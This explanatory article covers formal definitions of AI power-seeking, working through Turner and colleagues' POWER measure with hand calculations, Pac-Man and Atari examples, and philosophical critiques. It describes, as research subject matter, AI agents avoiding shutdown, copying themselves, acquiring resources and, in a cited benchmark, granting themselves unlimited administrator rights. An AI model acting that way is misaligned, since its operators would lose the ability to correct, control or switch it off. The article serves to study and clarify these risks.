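# State-based formal measures of power as definitions of AI power-seeking

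## Goals, states and what it means to have power

In research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), power-seeking means behaviour through which an AI system gains or keeps the ability to affect what happens next. Examples include copying itself to another machine, collecting money or computing capacity that its task does not need, and stopping its operators from switching it off. Researchers worry about this mostly in agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by choosing one action after another. The term is loose, because a person who puts savings in the bank also gains some ability to affect what happens next, and that is not alarming.

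State-based formal measures are one attempt to define "power-seeking" more precisely. Researchers describe every situation an agent can be in, score each one by how much the agent could achieve from there across many possible goals, and call an action power-seeking when it leads to higher-scoring situations than some alternative would. The best-known such measure comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). It uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical rewards.

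### A school-leaver's choices

Suppose someone has just left school and can either start work in a shop or enrol on a one-year course for electricians. Time moves in steps of a year, and there are four possible situations: just out of school, working in the shop, on the course, and working as an electrician. Each is a *state*, a complete description of how things stand at one moment. If having savings and having a driving licence each changed what could happen next, the description would have to include both, and there would be sixteen states instead of four.

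In each state the school-leaver can take certain *actions*. After leaving school, they can take the shop job or enrol. After the course, they can start work as an electrician or take the shop job after all. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that nobody who starts either job ever leaves it. A state that can't be left is a *terminal state*, and models of AI agents often use one to represent shutdown.

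An action may not always work; for example, one student in ten might fail the final exam. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a model that lists the states, the actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. MDPs originated in operations research in the 1950s, and ecologists, economists and health-care planners also use them. Their main restriction is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything that matters. The calculations below assume that every student passes the exam.

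Nothing so far is a goal. Goals come in through a *reward function*, a rule that gives each state a number. Suppose the school-leaver cares only about wages, and count those in tens of thousands of pounds a year: 2 for the shop, 3 for an electrician, 0 for the other two states. Wages in the distant future matter less to most people than wages soon, so the model also needs a *discount rate*, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. Reward a year away counts γ times as much as reward now, reward two years away counts γ² times as much, and so on. With γ at 0.9, the two plans come out like this:

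Shop: 0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 2 + … = 18

Course, then electrician: 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.729 × 3 + … = 24.3

Both sums have infinitely many terms, but their totals are finite because the discount makes each term smaller than the last. The course has the higher total, but the shop would be better for someone very impatient. With γ at 0.5, the shop is worth 2 and the course only 1.5. Researchers call an agent with γ near 1 far-sighted, and much in the study of power-seeking depends on how far-sighted the agent is.

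A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state, such as "enrol, then become an electrician". The *optimal value* of a state is the highest total discounted reward that any policy can earn from there under a given reward function. For the wage-minded school-leaver at γ = 0.9, the optimal value of being fresh out of school is 24.3. This value would be the same for a school-leaver too lazy to enrol, because it depends on the best possible policy, even if the agent follows a much worse one.

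### Power to and power over

Now suppose nobody knows whether the school-leaver wants wages or free time. Someone who wants free time might put the shop at 3 and electrical work at 1. If we count rewards from next year onwards and keep γ at 0.9, the best plan for wages is worth 27 from the course and 18 from the shop. The best plan for free time is worth 27 from either, because a person on the course can still go and work in the shop. So being on the course is as good as being in the shop if the goal is free time, and better if it is wages.

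Turner and colleagues formalise this intuition. Their score, POWER, is roughly a state's optimal value averaged over a *reward distribution* (the assumed probabilities of the different reward functions), minus the reward for that state and rescaled. They define an action as power-seeking relative to another if it leads to states with more POWER.

Turner and colleagues base the score on the *dispositional* view of power, citing Faridun Sattarov's 2019 book *Power and Technology*. On this view, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and one has it whether or not one is using it. Sattarov's example, which a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews repeats, is literacy, since a literate person is able to read even when asleep. Turner and colleagues use the example of money, which helps with many goals. They also point out that a physically restrained person has little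 power because most goals are then harder to pursue.

Sattarov defends pluralism, the view that each analysis of power captures one aspect of something complicated, and does not present the dispositional view as the correct one. Turner and colleagues chose the aspect that an MDP can represent. This choice matters because much of the literature on power is about something else.

Philosophers and social scientists distinguish *power-to*, the ability to bring something about, from *power-over*, the ability to control or constrain someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) gives the classic definitions of each. On the power-over side, the sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their own will despite resistance, and the political scientist Robert Dahl held that A has power over B so far as A can get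 B to do what B would not otherwise do. On the power-to side, Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as "present means" to "some future apparent Good". The political theorist Hanna Pitkin supported this side with etymology, since "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which mean "to be able". Hobbes's definition is close to that of Turner and colleagues, who score what an agent's present position allows it to get later and therefore leave out the present state's reward.

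The school-leaver who enrols gains power-to without taking anything from anyone else, whereas a shop manager who can dismiss the staff has power over them. Public worry about AI is largely about power-over, in the form of machines that people can no longer stop or overrule, but the score measures power-to.

Philosophers disagree about whether power over others (power-over) is a kind of general ability to act (power-to), and the answer affects what a score of general ability can show about an AI system's control over people. Some hold that power-over is one kind of power-to, namely the ability to impose one's will on others. Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that defining power as power-to hides the conflict that makes power worth studying, but in 2005 he adopted a dispositional definition, which treats power as a capacity. If his later view is right, a score of general ability should reflect control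 over people whenever such control would help with enough goals. Others, including Pitkin, think the two are different concepts and should not be merged. On that view, an AI system's score could rise while its control over people stayed the same. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they also write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER disempower anyone.

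### Why AI researchers want a formal measure

The demand for a formal measure of power came from an informal claim by AI researchers. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk given in March 2008, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess when it is turned off, so being off is a very bad outcome by its own standard. Unless its builders design it with great care, it will resist being turned off, and it will also try to copy itself to other machines and take resources. It needs no malice towards people to do this, only the goal of playing chess and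 enough intelligence to work out what stands in the way.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis holds that some things raise the chances of reaching one's goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology, and resources. An AI system whose only aim is to calculate the digits of pi would have reason to want most of these. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug of the kind that people feel. For example, filing a tax return is convergent for people in modern societies, since not filing causes trouble for almost any plan, but people don't have a drive to do it.

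Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that power plays little explicit role in either paper. Later writers introduced the concept because most items on these lists look like forms of power. A dead agent has no power to pursue its goals, and a rich agent has more power than a poor one.

The informal thesis does not specify how wide "a wide range" of goals is, or who chooses the range. Bostrom's sentence also leaves a gap between what would help an agent and what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this gap with the example of money, which would serve many of Thorstad's goals. It does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A formal measure helps with the first problem, because computing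 an average over goals requires specifying the goals and how likely each one is. It can help only partly with the second. Optimal value shows what would be useful for a goal, but predicting a system's behaviour requires further assumptions about how it came to have its goals and how well it pursues them.

Turner and colleagues were responding to a dispute between researchers who thought intelligent agents would have an incentive to seek power and others who thought this idea came from projecting human instincts onto machines. An MDP contains no instincts, so if most reward functions in one still favour actions that keep options open, the tendency comes from the structure of the environment and cannot be explained by anthropomorphism.

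### Outcome, causal role and motive

Researchers who say that an AI system "seeks power" can mean at least three things. Under an outcome definition, an action is power-seeking if it leads to states in which the agent has more power than it would have had after some other action. Under a causal definition, it is power-seeking if the agent took it partly because of the power it brings. Under a motive definition, it is power-seeking if the agent wants power or intends to get it.

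Turner and colleagues give an outcome definition. A causal definition must identify what produced the behaviour. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quoted by Thorstad, defines misaligned behaviour in this way, as unintended behaviour that arises "in virtue of problems with an AI system's objectives". *Cortex* (2026), a paper about language models, tests for motive by having a second AI model rate an answer from 1 to 4 for how clearly it expresses a willingness to gain or use power. That test measures what a model professes, which may not match what it would do.

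The same event can count as power-seeking under one definition and not under another. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) puts language models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gives them routine maintenance tasks. One task is to create a user called "auditor" who can read the system's logs and nothing more. The warning sign is a model that also gives itself unlimited administrator rights without a password. Judged by outcome, this is power-seeking, since a system with those rights can do far more than one without them. Judged by causal role, it depends on why the model did it. If the model misread the manual and changed the wrong file, gaining the rights does not explain its action. Judging it by motive would require evidence that the model wanted control, perhaps from the reasoning it writes out beside each command.

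Azarm and colleagues count any action that goes beyond what the task requires, whether or not the model states an intent. This is nearly an outcome definition, but its baseline is the task's requirements. If the task calls for administrator rights, taking them does not count, but it could still raise the model's POWER compared with declining.

Outcome definitions can be applied without knowing what a machine is thinking. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates this with agents that learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. They earned points only for hiding or finding, but the hiders still learned to drag blocks into place and lock them as barriers. Controlling the blocks was an effective strategy, and we can say so without claiming that the agents "wanted" control. The drawback is that such definitions apply the same label to a hider with a block, a student taking a course, and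 an AI system that has disabled its off switch.

Three questions therefore apply to every measure of this sort. The first is whose power it measures. In the Linux example, administrator rights give the model power, but a measure could equally score the human owner's power, and one score can rise without the other falling.

Another question is what, if anything, the score shows about intent. A school-leaver who enrols because a friend did ends up in the same state as one who enrols to keep options open, so a score assigned to states is the same for both.

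Which choice counts as power-seeking can depend on the goals assumed. In the school-leaver's case, the course was never worse than the shop because its students could still choose the shop at the end. If the course led only to electrical work, it would still win by 27 to 18 for someone who certainly wants wages, but it would lose by 9 to 27 for someone who certainly wants free time. If the two goals were equally likely, the shop would have the higher average, 22.5 against 18, and taking the dead-end job would become the power-seeking choice.

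## Two rooms and an off state: computing the score by hand

The school-leaver had only two possible goals, so averaging over them took one line of arithmetic. Turner and colleagues average over infinitely many, but in a small environment the sums are still short enough to do by hand. Their paper began as *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The version published in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, uses an environment of eight states.

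The agent starts outside two rooms and has three actions, which take it into the left room, into the right room, or into an off state that it can never leave. Each room has a doorway and two inner states, an upper and a lower one. The doors are one-way, so an agent that enters a room stays there for good. In the right room it can go from the doorway to either inner state, and from either inner state it can stay put or cross to the other. The left room is the same except that an agent in the upper state has to move to the lower state on the next step.

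A goal is a reward function that gives each of the eight states a random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and each state's reward independent of the others. The off state's reward is drawn in the same way, so in some reward functions it is the highest, and a far-sighted agent does best by switching itself off.

### From average value to POWER

The obvious way to score a state is by its *average optimal value*, which is its optimal value averaged over the reward functions. In the off state, the agent collects the same reward r at every step forever, so the discounted total is r/(1 − γ). The average r is 1/2, so with γ = 0.9 the off state's average optimal value is 5.

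In the lower-right state, the agent first collects that state's reward, which averages 1/2. From the next step on, it can stay in whichever inner state has the higher reward. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, because two random points cut the line from 0 to 1 into three pieces of equal average length, and the higher point is at the end of the second piece. In general, the highest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1). The later steps therefore add (2/3) × γ/(1 − γ), which is 6 at γ = 0.9, for a total of 6.5.

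So the right room already scores higher than the off state, but average optimal value has two faults. It grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The off state's 5 becomes 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999, though the agent can do no more there than before. It also includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can't change. In this environment that reward averages 1/2 in every state, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but with other reward distributions it could. If the right doorway usually had an enormous reward, an agent standing there would have a high average optimal value however little it could do next.

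Turner and colleagues subtract the present reward and rescale what is left:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, V* is its optimal value under a reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. The factor (1 − γ)/γ makes the result a reward per step. For example, an agent that receives 1 at every step from the next one onwards has a discounted total of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor turns that total back into 1. At γ = 0.9, multiplying by the factor is the same as dividing by 9, so the off state scores (5 − 0.5)/9 = 1/2 and the lower-right state scores (6.5 − 0.5)/9 = 2/3. Neither score changes with γ.

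In an appendix, Turner and colleagues prove that the formula is equivalent to a more intuitive calculation: drawing a goal, taking the best next action for it, multiplying the value of continuing from there by 1 − γ, and averaging the results over goals. The agent knows its goal before it moves, so POWER measures how useful it is to have a choice once you know what you want. If the agent had to commit to a plan before the rewards were drawn, every plan would average 1/2 per step and the rooms would score no higher than the off state.

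### The left room

Suppose the agent is in the lower state of the left room, the lower state has reward 0.4, the upper has 0.8, and γ is 0.9. If the agent stays put, it gets 0.4 per step. It can't stay in the upper state, so its best plan is to alternate between the two for ever. That gives 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and so on, a discounted average of about 0.61 per step. This is slightly above the plain average of 0.6 because the 0.8 comes first. In the right room, the same two rewards would give the agent 0.8 at every step.

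In general, call the lower reward a and the upper reward b. When a is at least as large as b, the agent stays put and gets a. When b is larger, it alternates and gets (b + γa)/(1 + γ). One expression covers both cases:

(max(a, b) + γa)/(1 + γ)

The average of max(a, b) is 2/3 and the average of a is 1/2, so the lower-left state's score is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). For the upper-left state, where the agent must move down next, the two averages are swapped, so the score is (1/2 + 2γ/3)/(1 + γ).

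| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ = 0.5 | POWER, γ = 0.9 | POWER as γ nears 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 5.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Upper left | 5.71 | 0.556 | 0.579 | 0.583 |
| Lower left | 5.79 | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| Lower right | 6.50 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The lower-left score falls as the agent becomes more far-sighted. An impatient agent cares mostly about the next step, when it can be in either inner state, just as in the right room. A patient agent also cares that it will have to come back down repeatedly.

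The left doorway has the same score as the lower-left state because the agent can go to the same two states from either. The right doorway likewise scores 2/3.

### A floor, a ceiling and the cost of a step

The off state scores 1/2, although the paper describes a deactivated agent as having no control over the future and so no power. With rewards drawn in this way, 1/2 is the lowest score any state can have, because it is the average reward for an agent with only one possible future, whether that future is an off state or a long corridor with no turnings. The scores also depend on the reward scale. If rewards ran from 10 to 11, the off state would score 10.5 and the lower-right state 10.67. The ranking of the states is therefore meaningful but the ratio between their scores is not, so it would be a mistake to say that the right room gives "a third more power" than being off.

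POWER also has an upper limit, the average of the highest reward anywhere in the environment, because no policy can do better than collect the highest reward at every step. With eight states that limit is 8/9, or about 0.89. An agent would reach it if it could step directly to any state and stay there. The start state comes fairly close for a far-sighted agent, at about 0.81. From there the agent can still settle in any of four states (off, lower left and the two on the right), which alone would give 4/5, and moving up and down in the left room adds a little more.

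Turner and colleagues also bound how much the scores of two neighbouring states can differ. If the agent can get from each state to the other in one step with certainty, their scores differ by at most (c − b)(1 − γ), where b and c here are the lowest and highest possible rewards. This is because an agent in the worse state can move to the better one in one step and then act as if it had started there, so it loses at most one step's worth of reward. The two inner states of the left room are neighbours of this kind. At γ = 0.9 their scores differ by about 0.009, well below the limit of 0.1.

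For a far-sighted agent, large differences in POWER come from moves that it can't quickly undo. If the agent could step from the off state back to the start whenever it liked, the scores of the two states could differ by at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Being switched off lowers POWER much more here because the model makes it permanent.

Delay also lowers the score. In a corridor with no turnings, the agent's score is a weighted average of the floor, 1/2, and the score at the far end. The floor gets more weight when the corridor is longer or γ is lower. For example, a state from which the agent can go straight to either of two terminal states has a score of 2/3. A state from which it must wait one step before choosing among three terminal states has a score of (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4, which is higher than 2/3 only when γ is above 2/3.

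### What makes an action POWER-seeking

An action is POWER-seeking relative to another if it leads to states with higher average, or expected, POWER. Suppose a faulty door opens into the right room 60% of the time and switches the agent off the other 40%. Trying the door has an expected POWER of 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. At γ = 0.9 the left room has a POWER of 0.588, so trying the door is POWER-seeking relative to going left. At γ = 0.5 the left room has a POWER of 0.611, so going left is POWER-seeking relative to trying the door.

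*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Alexander Turner's blog post about the paper, illustrates this dependence on patience with two flatmates who make a deal. One picks today's ice cream shop and the other decides where they will live next year. The flatmate who picks the shop gets more power from the deal if only the near future counts, but the other gets more if the far future counts.

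The definition only compares two actions in the same state. Going left is POWER-seeking relative to switching off but not relative to going right, and there is no threshold above which an action is POWER-seeking in itself. The agent's score also need not rise, and here every move out of the start state lowers it. A far-sighted agent that goes right drops from about 0.81 to 0.67, but the move is still POWER-seeking relative to both alternatives because they would have lowered the score more. Someone who hears that an AI system "took the power-seeking action" would probably not expect its score to have fallen.

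The blog post treats the comparative form as a strength. Its example is a clown who steals millions of dollars from organised crime and then burns the money. According to the post, whether he gained power is a badly posed question, because stealing the money was power-seeking and burning it gave the power up. That seems right, and the same goes for much ordinary behaviour, since people gather money in order to spend it. An agent that always took the most POWER-seeking action available would often keep its options open and never use any of them.

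The definition also doesn't imply that agents will choose POWER-seeking actions. In the lower-left state, staying put is POWER-seeking relative to going up, by 0.588 to 0.579 at γ = 0.9. But going up is optimal for half of all reward functions, those that give the upper state the higher reward. Turner and colleagues give a starker example in an appendix. A far-sighted agent chooses between a state that scores 3/4 and one that scores 2/3, and the lower-scoring choice is optimal for two thirds of the reward functions. Any claim that most goals favour seeking power therefore needs its own proof, and the paper's proof works by swapping rewards between states.

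### The same score for the skilled and the clumsy

POWER doesn't depend on how well the agent acts, just as optimal value was the same for a school-leaver too lazy to enrol. A grandmaster and a beginner who face the same opponent from the same chess position have the same POWER. So do a weak AI system and a strong one with the same access to the same computer. If a developer makes a system much more capable without changing its situation, its POWER doesn't change, although most people would say that the system can now do more.

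Turner and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Under some policy you choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery with high probability. Their more formal example has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. At the start, half the actions lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. On the left, half the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a first terminal state, one other action leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. A far-sighted agent has more POWER on the right because it can reach three terminal states there and only two on the left. With uniform rewards, its POWER is 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. But an agent that has to learn by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two special actions.

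To fix this, they replace the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. A function, *pol*, takes a goal and a discount rate and returns the policy the agent would follow. The new score is the average reward per step that those policies earn from the next step on, and ordinary POWER is the special case in which *pol* always returns an optimal policy. The paper follows one far-sighted agent from the start of this environment through three stages of learning. At first it knows nothing and acts at random, so with uniform rewards it scores 1/2. Once it has found every ending except the two hidden ones, it chooses the best of three and scores 3/4. Once it knows all five endings, it chooses the best of them and scores 5/6.

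At the middle stage, the agent can reach two endings by going left and only one by going right, so going left seeks more power by the new score, while going right seeks more power by ordinary POWER. The new score seems closer to what we mean by a real system's power.

The scores in the two-room example also depend on how the agent acts. An agent that acts at random whatever its goal scores 1/2 in every state, so it loses no power by being switched off. An agent that always did the opposite of what its goal required would score 1/3 in the right room, and would have more power if it were switched off.

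Computing the new score requires knowing what the agent would do for every goal in the distribution, and nobody knows that about a trained AI system. Ordinary POWER needs only a model of the environment and an assumption about goals. It is best read as an upper limit on what any agent could do from a state, and a particular agent may manage far less. The paper's main theorems still assume optimal play, though Turner and colleagues warn that the policies AI systems learn are rarely optimal.

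Later work dropped the assumption of optimal play. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which is also a chapter of Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers decision-makers that range from optimal to random. It argues that for a system to tend to seek power, it is enough that changing its settings can point it at different outcomes.

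Turner has since become much more critical of the original framework. In a note added to the blog post in May 2023, he called it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His complaint is more about the reward function than the optimal play. In the two rooms, the reward function represents what the agent is trying to get. In real training, reward is a signal that shapes what a system learns to do, and the resulting system need not be trying to get reward at all.

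## Pac-Man: why most goals favour staying alive

We can't predict which room an agent will enter just from the rooms' scores. To link scores to behaviour, Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man, in which the player's character eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase him. They keep the maze, the ghosts and the rules of movement but remove the points, which leaves an MDP without a goal. If a ghost touches Pac-Man, he enters a "game over" state that he can't leave.

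"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" analyses a position in which a ghost is just to Pac-Man's left. If he goes left he dies at once, and if he goes any other way he can still reach thousands of situations that he could keep up for ever. The paper concludes that most reward functions make it better not to go left, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring. There are exceptions, since a big enough reward for the "game over" state makes dying the best move. Because there are infinitely many reward functions, a claim about "most" of them needs a way of counting them.

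### Counting goals

A cut-down version of the game in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* has only three endings. Pac-Man can die now, or he can survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose a goal assigns 10 to dying, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple. A *permutation* of this goal gives the same three numbers to the endings in another order, and there are six possible orders:

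| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

The six make up the goal's *orbit*. Dying is best in two of them and surviving in four, and any three different numbers give the same split. If two of the numbers are equal, say 10, 10 and 0, there are only three orders. Dying ties with one of the fruits in two of them, and survival is strictly better in the third, so dying is never the only best option.

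Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote. Each member of an orbit votes on a question such as which of two states has more POWER, or which of two actions is more likely to be optimal. Members for which the two are equal abstain. An inequality holds for "most" goals if, in every orbit, it gets at least as many votes as its opposite. Because votes are counted within each orbit, this definition doesn't require deciding whether goals with rewards of 10, 5 and 0 are more common than goals with 100, 3 and 1.

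In the 2021 paper, "most goals" means most of the reward distributions in an orbit. A distribution can put all its probability on one reward function, so the results also cover an agent whose goal we know exactly. If every state instead draws its reward independently from the same distribution, as in the two-room example, shuffling the states changes nothing. The orbit then has one member, so whatever holds for most of the orbit holds for that distribution.

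This result depends on weighting every reward function in an orbit equally. Turner and colleagues concede that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others, and that designers usually try to write a good reward function. But they argue that it may still be hard to find a member of the orbit that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad goes further and objects to the counting of states itself.

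### Why the larger set wins

An agent in the lower-left state can stay there or alternate between its room's two inner states. An agent in the lower-right state has the same two options in its own room, and can also move up and stay up. If we swap the names of the two lower states, and of the two upper states, the left room's options become two of the right room's three. In the paper's terms, the right-hand options *contain a copy* of the left-hand ones.

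This copy makes it possible to pair up goals. For example, one goal gives rewards of 0.9 for the lower-left state, 0.2 for the upper-left, 0.5 for the lower-right and 0.4 for the upper-right. Counting from the next step, the agent can get 0.9 per step by staying in the lower-left state or 0.5 by staying in the lower-right, so this goal favours the left. Swapping the rewards of the two rooms produces a goal that favours the right, because the agent can then get 0.9 per step there and only 0.5 on the left.

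The swap always turns a goal that favours the left into one that favours the right. With the new rewards, an agent on the right can copy whatever the agent on the left did before, so it does at least as well. An agent on the left can only do things that the agent on the right could already do, so it does no better than that agent did. Repeating the swap brings back the original goal, so no two goals turn into the same one. In every orbit, therefore, at least as many goals favour the right as favour the left.

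The right can be better both before and after the swap, because the pairing doesn't work in reverse. Suppose the rewards are 0.7 for the lower-left state, 0.1 for the upper-left, 0.4 for the lower-right and 0.8 for the upper-right. The agent gets 0.8 per step on the right, by moving up and staying, and 0.7 on the left. After the swap, it gets 0.7 on the right. The left now has 0.4 below and 0.8 above, as in the earlier calculation, so the agent gets only about 0.61 there at γ = 0.9.

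Turner and colleagues prove the general version for every discount rate. If one state's options contain a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward distributions. They also prove that, under some further conditions on the environment, actions that keep a larger set of options open tend to be optimal. They give the example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. If the robot breaks the vase straight away, it loses options, so optimal policies tend to avoid doing that.

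The weakness is that the copy must be exact, down to the timing of each move and the probability of each outcome. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have such exact symmetries, and that irregular randomness can break them.

### Shutdown and the patient agent

For Pac-Man they use results for γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future. Nothing that happens on the way to its final situation affects that average, so only the situations it can sustain for ever need to match.

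The result on shutdown, Corollary 6.14, applies to any state where the agent could stay for ever. If the agent can also reach other such states, then for most reward functions it does at least as well by ending up somewhere else. As in the table of fruit, whenever one state has the highest reward, swapping its reward with another state's makes the other state the best place to end up. If there are at least two other such states, as there are in nearly any interesting environment, the reward functions that favour ending up elsewhere sometimes outnumber those that favour the original state.

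The corollary by itself allows the agent to pass through the state. For example, a robot may pause in the middle of a room on its way elsewhere, and the corollary implies only that it tends not to stay there forever. But an agent cannot leave shutdown, so it must never enter it if it is to end up anywhere else. Agents that maximise average reward therefore tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, they tend not to go left, though they may still die later if a later "game over" screen is the ending with the highest reward.

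In the small two-room example, with uniformly distributed rewards and γ close to 1, switching off is optimal for about 24% of reward functions, going left for about 29% and going right for about 47%. Going right is optimal more often than either alternative, but for less than half of all reward functions. "Most" here refers to a comparison between two options, though readers could easily take it to mean a majority of all goals.

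The share of goals that favour staying alive also depends on how much the agent cares about the future. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* describes a game in which the agent can eat candy now, which ends the game, or wait and then choose between chocolate and hugging a friend. When the agent hardly cares about the future, eating candy and waiting are each optimal for half of all reward functions. When it cares a great deal, waiting is optimal for two thirds, because it leaves two of the three endings available. The same happens near the end of a game of noughts and crosses, where a move that leaves five endings open is optimal for 50% of a far-sighted agent's goals, while each move that ends the game is optimal for 10%.

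Corollary 6.14 covers only the limit of complete patience, γ = 1. Turner and colleagues show that POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so an action that is strictly POWER-seeking at γ = 1 is also POWER-seeking when γ is close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding result for optimal behaviour to future work.

John Wentworth, who reviewed the blog post, raised a different limitation. An MDP represents the whole world at each moment as a single state with no parts, which makes it hard to describe a resource or two agents competing for one. Wentworth argued, and Turner agreed, that the theorems show that agents seek options but don't identify the features of the world that provide those options.

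### A high score and a popular choice

Turner wrote in a forum comment that people commonly read his results as meaning that optimal agents go where they have more POWER, which is usually right but sometimes false. POWER measures how well an optimal agent can achieve each goal from a state, averaged over all goals. The claim about behaviour is about how many goals are best served by going to that state. A state can therefore have more POWER because it is much better for a minority of goals, even if most goals are better served by going elsewhere.

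This happens in the appendix example, where most goals favour a state that scores 2/3 over one that scores 3/4. The agent can eventually end up in any of three places from the higher-scoring state, but in only two of them from the other. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the best of the three places is one of those two with probability 2/3, and the agent then does better to go through the lower-scoring state because the other route is longer.

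A critic of the paper gave a simpler example of a car on a one-way street. There are four parking spaces in a row, and the car is in the first. Staying there keeps all four available and gives a patient driver a POWER of 4/5, while moving to the second space leaves three and gives 3/4. But the first space is the best one for only a quarter of goals, so three quarters favour moving, even though it gives less POWER.

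How useful a high-scoring place is also depends on where the agent starts. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* points out that someone who wants to reach a random point on Earth will probably start by driving to the airport, but someone whose private jet can fly anywhere doesn't need to, although the airport offers just as many flights in both cases. In the forum comment, Turner preferred to say that agents tend towards the parts of the future that give them more control from where they are now.

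When two actions lead to separate sets of final situations and one set contains a copy of the other, the action that leads to the larger set tends to be both POWER-seeking and optimal for average reward. Turner and colleagues think that such choices are fairly common where actions are irreversible, and shutdown is an obvious case.

Rankings based on what holds for "most" reward distributions are valid only pair by pair. In the two rooms, most distributions give the off state less POWER than the lower-left state, and most give the lower-left state less than the lower-right. This does not mean that most agree with the whole ranking, because the distributions that satisfy one comparison may not satisfy the other. If each comparison holds for 60 distributions in 100, both may hold for as few as 20.

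### Agents that need not play well

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, keeps the counting argument but drops the assumption that the agent plays optimally. A decision-maker here is any procedure that takes some settings and returns the probability of each outcome. For an optimal agent, the settings are a reward function, but they could be anything one can shuffle.

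The procedure is *retargetable* from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some permutation of its settings turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n permutations do this, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In the game with three endings, A is death and B is the two fruits. Swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's redirects the agent, so n is 2.

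Some very poor decision-makers pass this test. One that picks an ending at random survives two times out of three whatever its settings. One whose setting is a number from 1 to 6, and which dies only on a 1, survives on five of its six settings. An agent that always picks the ending its goal ranks lowest avoids the ghost for four of the six goals in the table. A procedure that always walks into the ghost fails, because no setting affects it.

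This theorem shows only that retargetable decision-makers tend towards the larger set of outcomes, and it doesn't involve POWER. Turner and Tadepalli call this tendency power-seeking on intuitive grounds, since an agent has options only while it is alive.

Their case study is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. It is hard for AI agents because points are rare. The player starts in a room with a ladder and has five actions, only one of which leads down the ladder. If a procedure chooses by the reward attached to each action, then in every orbit at least four times as many settings make it choose one of the other four actions as make it climb down. But if the player dies unless it climbs down, a procedure that chooses by later outcomes will tend to climb down, because far more outcomes can be reached that way. The prediction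 can therefore reverse depending on whether the settings attach to actions or to outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli next ask which screen the agent will see at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that maximises the reward of that final screen tends to leave. But a real training algorithm must first discover the way out. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, can't learn to leave the first room, whatever the rewards. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can find a sword there. If the agent it trains stays in the first room, the key there must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two values sends the agent out for the sword. Go-Explore, which explores far more of the game, should be even more retargetable.

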